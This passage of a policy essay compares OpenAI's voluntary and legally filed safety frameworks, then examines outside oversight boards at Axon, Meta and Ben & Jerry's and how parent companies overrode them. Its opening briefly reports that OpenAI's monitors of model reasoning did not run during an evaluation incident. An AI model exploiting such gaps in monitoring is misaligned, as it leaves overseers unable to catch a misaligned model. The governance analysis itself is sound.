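The safeguard disputed in February came up again after the Hugging Face attack. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misaligned models in internal use. OpenAI has since acknowledged, in a statement quoted by Not For Private Gain, that its monitors of the models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". This suggests that the missing safeguard was more than a technicality, although the attack is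 not evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous, because it involved an unreleased model.

### A second framework, written for the law

On 28 May 2026, less than four months after the allegation, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU Code. Anthropic had published a similar document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher judges it "significantly thinner" than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic later dropped that policy's promise to pause unilaterally without changing its own legal duties.

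OpenAI's two documents compare as follows:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident |
| Areas of risk | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
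| Most dangerous cyber level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No automatic halt; no release unless the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Misaligned models inside OpenAI | Specific safeguards at the High cyber level | "Appropriate" measures, not tied to a cyber level |
| Internal use | Covers major internal systems and dangerous models in development | Covers internal use "in some cases" |
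| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses thresholds and safeguards, then advises the chief executive | Its advice informs a written justification |
| Outside testing | If OpenAI thinks it warranted and it is feasible | OpenAI "may solicit" it |
| A rival with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own, on conditions | No such exception |
| Changes to the document | Chief executive decides after advice | Legal staff oversee them; a board committee reviews material ones; OpenAI publishes reasons within 30 days |

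Not For Private Gain calls the legal document "watered-down". Its best example is that the legal document omits a required halt to development. The top cyber level in the legal document matches the Critical level in the voluntary document almost word for word, but reaching it has no fixed consequence. OpenAI may approve further development if it finds the remaining risk acceptable, and it defines "acceptable" itself.

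Other parts of the criticism are weaker. OpenAI's promise of outside testing was already conditional in the voluntary document, so "may solicit" takes away less than it seems to. The legal document also covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk, and it requires OpenAI to explain its changes publicly. The voluntary document was not especially strict either. Months before the legal document appeared, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) had concluded that *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

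The critics also object that the Safety Advisory Group has lost its defined responsibilities. The legal document refers readers to the voluntary one for details of how OpenAI makes release decisions. Even if a court treated those details as binding, they would give the group little protection, because they let the chief executive decide without it.

The legal document makes an override slightly harder in one respect: OpenAI must document why a model's risks are acceptable and what could make that justification fail, even when the advisers object. Failing to do so would violate the legal document and expose the company to a penalty. The voluntary framework already promises published reasoning for major releases and lets the board's committee demand reports, but breaking those promises carries no set fine. OpenAI has not promised to record the advisers' objection in the justification or to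 publish the justification in full.

In the EU, OpenAI assigns oversight to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, a company in its own group. The parent company could presumably replace those directors if they resisted a launch.

### Did the penalties lead to a weaker document?

OpenAI's introduction to the legal document supports part of the critics' case. It says the company designed the document to meet "baseline legal requirements" and left practices that go further to the Preparedness Framework. SB 53 encourages this choice because the attorney general can enforce every extra promise in the legal document. Companies face no penalty for leaving such promises out as long as the document still covers the required topics.

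Precise promises carry the most legal risk. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI promised not to release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular honesty test. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a model that lied 71.9% of the time, and the company argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Under SB 53, a numerical limit like this would be easy to use against the company in court, whereas a promise of "appropriate" measures would be much harder to enforce.

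Legal penalties could also distort companies' judgment of what their models can do. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure, but OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex rested on a declaration of this kind. Fining companies that reach the opposite conclusion about their models would add to the pressure.

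None of this proves that OpenAI wrote the second document out of fear of fines. A $1 million penalty is too small to worry the company much, although the EU's fines and the prospect of a lawsuit might. There are also ordinary reasons for a separate text, since California and the EU define risks differently from OpenAI and their rules cover subjects, such as incident reporting, that the Preparedness Framework barely mentions.

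OpenAI replies that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and its conduct since May supports this. It applied that framework to Astra in its August announcement and paused part of the work, although the legal document did not require an automatic pause. OpenAI still uses both documents, but the critics are right that it made the enforceable promises weaker than the voluntary ones.

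SB 53 may still partly cover the voluntary framework. It prohibits false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, which could include a false claim to have followed the Preparedness Framework. The attorney general might also argue that the Preparedness Framework is part of OpenAI's legal framework, because the act defines a framework broadly and OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices. A court might well reject that argument, since OpenAI has named the other document as its framework under the act.

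Setting minimum standards would close the gap more reliably, but legislators may not be the right people to write them. Gallagher reports the policy analyst Dean Ball's view that SB 53's flexibility is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher proposes copying financial accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Until AI has such standards, the difference between OpenAI's two documents matters most when the company changes a commitment. If OpenAI leaves the halt at the Critical level out of its promised rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, it can argue that SB 53 does not require it to explain why.

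## Axon and Meta: outside boards whose advice the company may refuse

Axon makes Tasers and police body cameras, and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. Both companies recruited outside experts to judge some of their most disputed decisions. Axon's AI ethics board could only advise. Meta's Oversight Board can make binding rulings on individual posts, but Meta may refuse its recommendations on general rules as long as it replies publicly within 60 days. In 2022 Axon made a major announcement without its board's agreement, and Meta did the same in 2025.

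### Advice that Axon took

Axon's board had twelve members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. Its first major subject was face recognition. After a year of meetings and research, the board concluded in 2019 that the technology was too unreliable for body cameras and performed unequally across races and genders. It asked Axon not to develop face-matching products, and Axon agreed, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. The Policing Project is a centre at New York University's law school, and its director, Barry Friedman, chaired the board.

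Board members also said they had persuaded Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media, though the company had rejected their advice at other times. The face recognition decision is good evidence that the board had influence, because police forces wanted the product. But a public backlash was also pushing large technology companies to stop selling face recognition to police, so Axon gave up less by refusing than it would have without that backlash.

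### The vote against a pilot

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot and fire remotely. *Axon’s Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the board's work on the proposal, which took more than a year. Members ruled out some uses early, such as crowd control at protests, and chose to examine the one they found most persuasive, in which an officer facing an armed person would send a drone instead of firing a gun. An ordinary Taser reaches only 25 feet, so officers who cannot safely get that close often shoot.

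The board then designed the safest pilot it could. A supervisor would have to confirm that each use was lawful before the weapon could fire, a human would make every decision to use force, and local legislators would have to authorise the programme. After writing these rules, members voted in May 2022 on whether the pilot should go ahead if Axon adopted them all. They rejected it by eight votes to four.

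The four supporters thought the safeguards were strong enough to justify a trial in a few cities, given that US police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year. The majority's objections were mostly about policing, not the drone. The United States has some 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and many do not enforce their own use-of-force rules. Members worried that a successful pilot would lead to sales well beyond the careful agencies that took part, and that competitors would copy the weapon without the safeguards.

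Axon had a fair case for disagreeing with these arguments. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, pointed out that the former police chiefs on the board had supported the pilot. He also defended the board's lack of formal power. He wrote that the board was meant to bring in "police-skeptical view points", and that if it could govern the company, Axon would have to add members more sympathetic to the police. A company may indeed be willing to appoint harsher critics to an advisory board than to one whose approval it needs.

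### Two days' notice

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A week later an Axon employee emailed Friedman to say that the company would develop Taser drones after all and present them as an answer to school shootings. The board had about 48 hours to respond, according to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). Friedman called an emergency meeting and repeatedly urged the company to wait. "I begged Rick not to go public", he told The Markup in *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

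Smith announced the plan on 2 June. Drones would wait in school ceilings, and a remote operator would use the school's cameras to help fly one at an attacker. Axon mentioned the board's opposition about 1,200 words into its press release. After heavy criticism that day, it also published the board's full response on Twitter.

Smith's announcement overrode the board by going ahead with an armed drone after the board had voted against even a small trial, and before it had a chance to explain its vote to him. The announcement also bypassed the board by proposing to use the drone in schools, which the board had discussed only briefly and never evaluated. Members said that Axon had promised to consult them before such an announcement. They got two days' warning, which let them object but was too short to examine the plan. They still found obvious problems with it. Attackers often wear body armour,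 which a Taser may not penetrate, and a drone cannot open a classroom door, a problem Axon later suggested solving by cutting holes in the doors.

Smith said in his defence that he had gone public to start a discussion with more people, and that the drone was still only an idea. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) describes an interview in which he rejected the accusation that Axon was exploiting a tragedy. He told critics that the ethics board would "have a say" in what happened next, but by then some members were already considering whether to stay.

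### Nine resignations and a pause

On 6 June nine of the twelve members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. They could not accept the company rushing ahead while they urged it to slow down, after it had promised to consult them.

The votes support their account. Only eight members had opposed the pilot, so at least one of the nine who resigned must have supported it. The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school* identifies one such member as Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organiser from Chicago. She had been willing to let police test the weapon but was stunned by the plan for schools. Fewer members might have resigned if Axon had openly overridden the pilot vote and done nothing more.

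Axon paused the project, and the board disbanded soon afterwards. Friedman and colleagues present the pause as a response to the resignations. Smith's explanation, quoted by Police Magazine, was that "considerable public discussion" had given the company a deeper appreciation of the issues, and he admitted that it had moved quickly. Both explanations could be true, because much of the public discussion was about the resignations. The pause came within days of the announcement, so it is still unusually clear evidence that a safety body with no formal power can set back a chief executive's plans.

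The members could explain their resignations publicly partly because Smith had announced the plan. Their non-disclosure agreements barred them from revealing unannounced products but let them discuss what Axon had already disclosed. In January 2023 the nine published a report that gave the majority's reasons for opposing the pilot and described the safeguards the whole board had designed. If Axon had quietly started work on the school drone, the members could have resigned but could not have told the public why. A chief executive who learned from this episode might therefore keep the next disputed project secret for longer.

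After resigning, the advisers had little leverage left over Axon. They no longer saw its plans early or voted on them, and Axon could recruit new advisers who had not shared their experience. Resignations from OpenAI have the same limit. A threat to resign can influence several decisions, but members can carry it out only once. The threat also weakens if the company finds it can survive the departures.

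### A new council and a larger drone business

In September 2022 Axon introduced a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Axon calls it independent, but The Markup found that an Axon executive vice-president led it. A year after the council's launch, its operating principles and reports were not on Axon's website, and Axon had apparently removed the old board's reports. Axon now publishes annual reports on the council's work. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council reviews "a limited number of early stage products per year". If Axon chooses which products, it can bypass the council without breaking any rule.

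Axon's pause on Taser drones did not last long as company policy. At a conference in January 2023, Smith announced partnerships with drone makers, and Axon said it was still exploring the use of armed drones in schools. That spring, a foundation that promotes non-violence asked shareholders to end the Taser-drone programme, citing the former board's concerns. Open MIC's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-103* (2023), a letter from an investor-advocacy group, cited the same concerns and urged shareholders to vote for the proposal. It won 13.67% of the votes, according to PRI, a network of investors. The resignations had given critical shareholders a strong argument, but far too little support to make Smith change course.

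In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and small ground robots for police and soldiers. Some of Sky-Hero's machines could already make a noise as loud as a rifle to distract people. When The Markup asked whether the new council was advising on armed drones, Axon did not answer directly, but said it was still researching the idea and had no product for sale.

The wider drone business then grew quickly. By April 2025 Axon was offering Sky-Hero's machines to US police for looking inside buildings before officers entered, DRONELIFE (2025) reported. In November 2026 Axon agreed to invest another $1.2 billion in the drone maker Skydio, which would raise its stake to 37%. Axon will be the exclusive distributor of Skydio's drones to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public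 Safety Distribution Rights* (2026). This growth does not contradict the old board's advice, because most police drones only carry cameras and the board had thought unarmed drones might well be useful.

More than four years after Smith's announcement, Axon is not publicly known to have sold a Taser-armed drone. The resignations may have contributed to this substantial delay, but the weapon also faced technical problems, and Smith had always said delivery was a few years away. Another company has since taken up the idea. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* reported in July 2026 that schools in three states would install its drones for the coming academic year. The ethics board could make the project harder for Axon to pursue, but it had no influence over a competitor that had never asked for its advice.

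### Face recognition returns

In December 2025 Axon began testing face recognition on body cameras with the police in Edmonton, Canada. About 50 officers wore cameras that compared the people they filmed with watch lists of 7,065 names. Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* reports that officers did not learn of matches while on patrol, and that staff analysed the results later at the station. The police planned to run the trial only in daylight and until the end of December.

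In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) argued that the technology had become much more accurate and that the trial was research, not a product launch. He promised human review of every match. He also wrote that Axon was proceeding with "insights from" the new council, but he did not say what those insights were or whether the council had supported the trial.

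In 2019 the original board had objected to face recognition because it was not yet reliable enough, so better technology could be an honest reason for Axon to reconsider and run the trial. Friedman did not reject a pilot in principle, but he wanted Axon to publish its accuracy tests and let outside experts and local legislators examine the plan first. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle could still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. The board would have been the natural body to judge whether the technology had improved enough, but it no longer existed, and its members had given up their say when they resigned over the drones.

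Outside regulators had some say but were brought in late. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy risk assessment on the day the police announced the trial, and Biometric Update reported that the police had not obtained the commissioner's approval. In April 2026, Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* still described the trial as under way. Kate Robertson, a researcher there, considered the technology probably the riskiest police algorithm she had seen in Canada.

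Axon's next camera, the Body 5, will make such features easier to add. In its October announcement, Axon (2026) advertised 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models, with room for future AI tools. The announcement describes the council as a key part of responsible innovation and does not mention face recognition.

### What Meta must obey and what it may refuse

Meta's Oversight Board has more formal protection than either of Axon's bodies. It began hearing cases in 2020. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask it to review a decision to remove a post or leave it up, and Meta can refer cases too. The board's charter requires Meta to carry out the board's ruling on a post unless doing so could break the law.

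Meta pays for the board through a separate trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The trustees can remove a member for breaching the code of conduct but not for a ruling Meta dislikes, so the board's members are harder to replace than those of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Meta can still decide how much to give the board once the money runs out.

The board's binding power has forced Meta to reconsider at least one important decision. Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The board agreed that the suspension was justified but ruled that Facebook could not leave it open-ended. It gave the company six months to choose a proportionate penalty, and Facebook set the suspension at two years.

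Most of the board's potential influence lies in its policy recommendations, because a single ruling affects one post or account while a rule affects billions of posts. Two of Meta's formal replies show how widely its answers vary:

| Subject of the recommendations | Total | Accepted in full | Accepted in part | Still assessing | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's suspension (reply of June 2021) | 19 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
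| Cross-check (reply of March 2023) | 32 | 11 | 15 | 1 | 5 |

Cross-check was a programme that gave posts by politicians, celebrities and business partners extra review before Meta removed them. Meta accepted 81% of the recommendations on the programme at least in part, but only 34% in full. It refused a proposal to label some of the protected accounts publicly, arguing that a label could make those accounts a target. Because Meta had to reply, outsiders could judge that reason, whereas they could not judge Axon's reasons when it rejected advice in private.

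### Who decides what counts as implemented

Meta classifies its own replies to the board's recommendations. It can promise to implement a recommendation in full or in part, say it is assessing whether the change is feasible, or take no further action. It can also describe a recommendation as work it already does, in which case agreeing requires no change.

The board keeps a separate record of what happens to its recommendations afterwards. It counts a recommendation as implemented only if published information demonstrates it, and has another category for changes that Meta reports without publishing proof. It can also record that Meta "reframed" a recommendation, which means the company answered a different and usually easier proposal. But much of the evidence about how Meta enforces its rules is inside the company, so the board still depends on what Meta chooses to release. In 2021 the board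 complained that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming" about cross-check, which the board had come to understand better through press reports.

In December 2025 the board said Meta had acted on about 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. Such totals have generally included partial changes and work in progress, so the figure does not mean that Meta has fully adopted three-quarters of the advice. They also count a small technical request the same as a major policy change. As with the FDA's advisers, a high rate may also mean that the board has learned to ask for what Meta will accept.

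### The rules Meta changed in January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States and let users add notes to misleading posts instead. Meta also loosened its rules on immigration and gender, and began allowing users to call people mentally ill because of their sexual orientation or gender identity. Its automated systems would focus on illegal content and the most serious violations, and Meta would usually wait for a complaint before acting on lesser ones.

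Zuckerberg mainly argued that Meta removed too much legitimate speech and made too many mistakes. The board had often criticised Meta for wrongly removing posts, so parts of the plan addressed a concern it shared. But Meta did not ask the board for a formal opinion on the plan before announcing it. In 2022, by contrast, Meta had asked the board whether to keep removing false claims about COVID-19, and the board had held a public consultation before answering.

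In its first response, the board welcomed Meta's decision to revise its approach to fact-checking and said it would work with the company on the details. But one of its co-chairs, Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former prime minister of Denmark, told the BBC that she saw "huge problems" in the changes, including for gay and transgender people. Because the members did not resign together as Axon's had, they kept their power to rule on posts, but Meta avoided the kind of public break that had made Axon pause.

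In April the board issued its first rulings that took account of the new rules. It ordered Meta to remove three posts made during anti-immigrant riots in Britain the previous summer, but let the company leave up two videos that criticised transgender people's access to a women's bathroom and girls' sport. It also wrote that Meta had announced the January changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", without publishing any prior assessment of their effect on human rights. Its recommendations included assessing those effects and studying how well users' notes worked compared with fact-checking.

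Those recommendations required Meta to reply, but they came more than three months after the announcement. The reply could cover only what the board had proposed since then, and Meta could keep the new rules whatever it answered. In its report on the first quarter of 2025, Meta wrote that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half, while bullying and harassment on Facebook had risen slightly. The figures support part of Zuckerberg's case, but Meta produced them itself and they give little information about effects on particular groups.

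Later in 2025 Meta did consult the board about extending users' notes to other countries, asking what should lead it to leave a country out. The question was useful, especially for places where governments could manipulate the notes, but much narrower than whether to replace fact-checkers at all. Meta chooses which policy questions to refer and when. A list of compulsory referrals, like the one in the British nuclear licence, could have required Meta to consult the board before January 2025 and still left it free to refuse the advice.

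## Ben & Jerry's: an independent board against its parent company

Axon and Meta wrote the rules for their own outside boards, but the independent board of Ben & Jerry's got its powers from a contract. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream maker with a long record of political activism, in 2000, the merger agreement put the board in charge of the company's social mission. The directors chose their own successors, and Unilever promised not to dismiss any of them unless a majority of them asked it to. In 2022, Unilever nevertheless undid the board's best-known decision. In December 2025, a new parent company, Magnum, adopted rules that pushed the independent directors out.

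The case is relevant to AI companies because Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit have a similar design, in which people who pick their own successors can put a mission ahead of investors' profits. Ben & Jerry's tried that design for 25 years, much longer than either AI company has. However, its board protected a mission rather than safety, and its decisions about ice cream could not have caused a disaster.

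### A boundary that worked as an override

Unilever paid $326 million for Ben & Jerry's, or $43.60 a share, according to Just Food. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the board that came with the deal. Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats, one of them with the chief executive. Independent directors held the other nine and elected their fellow independent directors. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who criticised OpenAI's directors, served as an expert witness in an arbitration linked to one of the disputes.

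The agreement made the board primarily responsible for the company's historical social mission and for the essential integrity of its brand. A majority of directors could stop the chief executive from going ahead with a new product, an advertisement or a use of the trademark if they reasonably judged that it conflicted with the brand's integrity. Unilever kept primary responsibility for finance, operations and everything the agreement did not give to the board. It also appointed the chief executive, to whom all the staff reported.

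No clause let Unilever overrule the board, but the division of powers between them served as an override because many decisions involve both sets of powers. Ending sales in a region, for example, may express a political value, but it is also a commercial decision. Unilever could call such a decision financial or operational and act alone. Nobody inside the company could settle who was right, so the directors' main remedy was to sue. Food Online (2000) reported that two directors would have the power to sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement.

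For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disputes private. By the board's account, it objected in 2008 when the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever kept the factory open. The directors considered suing Unilever at times but did not.

### The dispute over sales in the West Bank

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had held the licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s. He also sold it in Israeli-controlled territories beyond the country's 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of where they live, so Zinger could not legally stop supplying the settlements. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of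 2022.

The two sides disagreed even about the announcement. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, controlled the website and added a promise that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board, which had authority over the mission, had not wanted this promise and told NBC News that the statement did not reflect its position.

Fried and Reiter argue that the board had exceeded its powers. They say the historical mission covered subjects such as sustainability and philanthropy, and the company's articles call the mission "nonpartisan". But the documents also offer some support for the board. The same passage of the articles commits the company to eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities", and the agreement expressly gave the board a say over trademark licences.

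More than 30 US states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six, including Florida, Texas and Illinois, ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever shares, less than 0.1% of a company then worth about $150 billion. Unilever also faced criticism from US senators and lawsuits in the US and Israel, including one from Zinger. Nelson Peltz, an investor who buys into underperforming companies and presses for changes, advised Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott.

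In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger without the board's consent, giving him permanent rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board sued on 5 July and asked for an injunction to stop the transfer, but Unilever had already closed the sale. In August a federal judge, Andrew Carter, refused the injunction because the board had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, even though the merger agreement stated that a breach would cause irreparable damage.

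The two sides settled in December 2022, and Zinger kept his rights. Unilever agreed to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups chosen by Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. In 2023 it added $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers. As a result of the override, Unilever promised at least $25 million and also faced legal fees and bad publicity. The settlement also strengthened the board on paper. According to the directors' court brief, Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the settlement required the board's approval for decisions affecting the mission or the brand's integrity.

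### Pressure on the chief executive

The settlement did not end the dispute. The directors allege that Unilever blocked four statements about Gaza, starting with a call for a ceasefire in December 2023, and threatened to dismantle the board. They also dispute Unilever's refusal to fund charities that Mittal chose, although an arbitrator found in March 2024 that the first refusals were reasonable. They sued again in November 2024. They say that two months later Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice cream business, stopped a post planned for Inauguration Day because it named Donald Trump. Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's.

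Much of the alleged pressure fell on the chief executive, Dave Stever, who had worked at Ben & Jerry's for more than 30 years. The directors claim that ter Kulve told him to fix the board and added, "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." In March 2025 Unilever told the board it planned to replace Stever within days. The merger agreement required Unilever to consult some of the directors in good faith first, and they complain that they got four days to respond to a decision it had considered for months. Unilever replied that Stever had resigned voluntarily, according to *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026). If the directors are right, Unilever could punish an executive for cooperating with the board without removing any directors.

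Jerry Greenfield, who co-founded the company with Ben Cohen, resigned in September 2025. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that the company had lost the independence he and Cohen had negotiated to preserve "in perpetuity". His resignation embarrassed Unilever but gave the board no new power.

### New owner, new rules

Unilever announced in March 2024 that it would spin off its ice cream brands. The split took effect on 6 December 2025, and Unilever kept 19.9% of the new company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). The directors' brief quotes Magnum's assurance to investors that Ben & Jerry's governance "will not change as a result of the Demerger".

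Magnum changed the bylaws within ten days. It imposed a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two other directors. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. By late January six of the eight members had left, and the two who remained had links to the parent company or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

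Magnum used a new term limit to replace directors. It says it set lawful conditions for serving on the board and did not remove anyone. The directors answer that the merger agreement contains no term limit and forbids removing directors, whatever the removal is called, unless a majority of them request it. Term limits are an ordinary way to refresh a board, and Mittal had served since 2008. But this one applied retroactively, came days after a change of owner and disqualified people who were suing the parent company, so it looks much more like a removal.

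Magnum also called Mittal "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal has sued for defamation and says Unilever tried to intimidate her into leaving, Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry’s Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026) reported. No court has yet ruled on these accounts.

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that the independent directors had no right to sue on the company's behalf over most of Unilever's promises. He did not find that Unilever had kept them. Castel acknowledged that the board's authority and the limits on its power to sue were "in tension" (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules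 and pursue missed payments on their own behalf.

The ruling exposes a weakness in the 2000 agreement that its drafters may not have noticed. If only the company can enforce a promise, and the parent appoints the person who runs the company, the parent is unlikely to be sued for breaking it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is better protected in this respect, because California's attorney general can go to court over the committee's authority.

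Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors. *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that they have experience in civil rights, environmental justice and free speech. Their backgrounds suit the mission, but the old independent directors did not choose them. *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that Cohen called the appointments improper, while a company spokesperson said they gave Ben & Jerry's the governance the merger agreement required.

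The company also plans to replace the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the charity it had funded for decades. Unilever stopped paying the foundation in 2025 and accused its trustees of resisting basic oversight. Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026) reports that the foundation will suspend operations at the end of December 2026 unless it wins in court.

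### Fried and Reiter's case for an override

Fried and Reiter blame the design of the board. They call its members "self-appointed mission guardians", people who can sacrifice investors' profits for a mission and answer only to themselves. Critics usually argue that such guardians will do too little for the mission, because the company needs investors' money and its staff own shares, but Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much.

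Fried and Reiter argue that a company can reward directors for raising profits, but cannot easily measure whether they have benefited society, so it cannot reward them for that. If investors cannot dismiss the directors either, nothing stops them from taking a costly decision that also fails to achieve its social purpose, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". At Ben & Jerry's, they argue, the directors damaged Unilever and turned a licensee whose contract was about to expire into a permanent owner. OpenAI's directors endangered their investors when they dismissed Altman in 2023, and afterwards Altman was still in charge and several safety-minded colleagues had left.

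| Company | What the guardians control | Can investors remove them? | Outcome by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's | Social mission and brand integrity | No, under the merger agreement | Sales made permanent in 2022; board emptied by early 2026 |
| OpenAI | The whole company | No | Dismissal of Altman reversed in 2023 |
| Anthropic | The choice of most directors | Yes, by a supermajority | No public conflict |

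Fried and Reiter see the same risk in OpenAI's 2025 structure, because the nonprofit's directors still choose their own successors and can immediately replace any company director whom shareholders remove. They do not expect another crisis soon, because OpenAI has new directors and strong competitors, and its engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. They worry about the longer term because OpenAI's future directors are as hard to predict as those of Ben & Jerry's were in 2000, when nobody expected the quiet board's successors to fight Unilever over the West Bank.

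Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement because of the stockholders' failsafe, which they call a "kill switch". They expect the threat alone to be enough, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid unreasonable decisions, and so will the directors they appoint. In an interview with Gioino, Fried predicted that if investors strongly disliked a plan, "the guardians will back off". He and Reiter think humanity would still be protected, because most investors would not oppose the trustees in a real emergency, and those who did might hesitate to act for fear of public criticism or government intervention.

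They also warn regulators not to rely on companies to appoint guardians voluntarily, because if only one or two AI companies have guardians, competitors can pursue whatever projects those companies give up.

### How well does the argument hold up?

Fried and Reiter reasonably exclude Patagonia and Bosch, which have no outside investors, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling charities depend on company profits. That leaves two failures, OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, and one company, Anthropic, whose override nobody has tested. The failures also had other causes. OpenAI's directors prepared badly, and Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff. Ben & Jerry's board worked for two decades without a public fight, which suggests that its design did not make a crisis inevitable. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that such a board might work indefinitely, and that they do not know why Anthropic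 has avoided a crisis.

The harm to investors is also hard to measure. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a short period around the July 2021 announcement. But Unilever published disappointing results the same week, and the headline of the news report they cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. Gioino gives a larger loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but by January 2022 investors were also reacting to Unilever's unpopular attempt to buy the drug company GSK's consumer health business. Comparing Unilever's shares with those of similar companies around the announcement might separate these causes, but Fried and Reiter do not do this. The divestments are better evidence of a reaction to the boycott itself. Gioino puts them at almost $1 billion, or about 0.7% of Unilever's value.

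The claim that the directors defeated their own aim is stronger. If they had done nothing, Zinger would have kept selling under a licence they could reconsider later. Instead he gained rights that do not expire. But he gained them because Unilever overrode the board, so the episode is also a warning about overrides. The merger agreement was vague about who had the final say, so each side could believe it would win. The directors might have achieved their aim if the agreement had clearly given the final say to them. A clear override might also have helped, because directors who knew Unilever could sell the rights would have had reason to negotiate before announcing anything.

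Ben & Jerry's is an awkward example of guardians whom nobody can remove, since Magnum got rid of them. Fried and Reiter reply that the courts may yet find Magnum's move unlawful, and that for more than four years everyone had behaved as if the directors were safe. Yet Unilever had overridden the directors in 2022 and, by their account, threatened to dismantle the board in 2023. They sued again instead of becoming more cautious. Perhaps they trusted their contract to protect them, in which case a clearer power of removal might have restrained them more. Still, their conduct gives no direct support to the idea that an override makes guardians careful.

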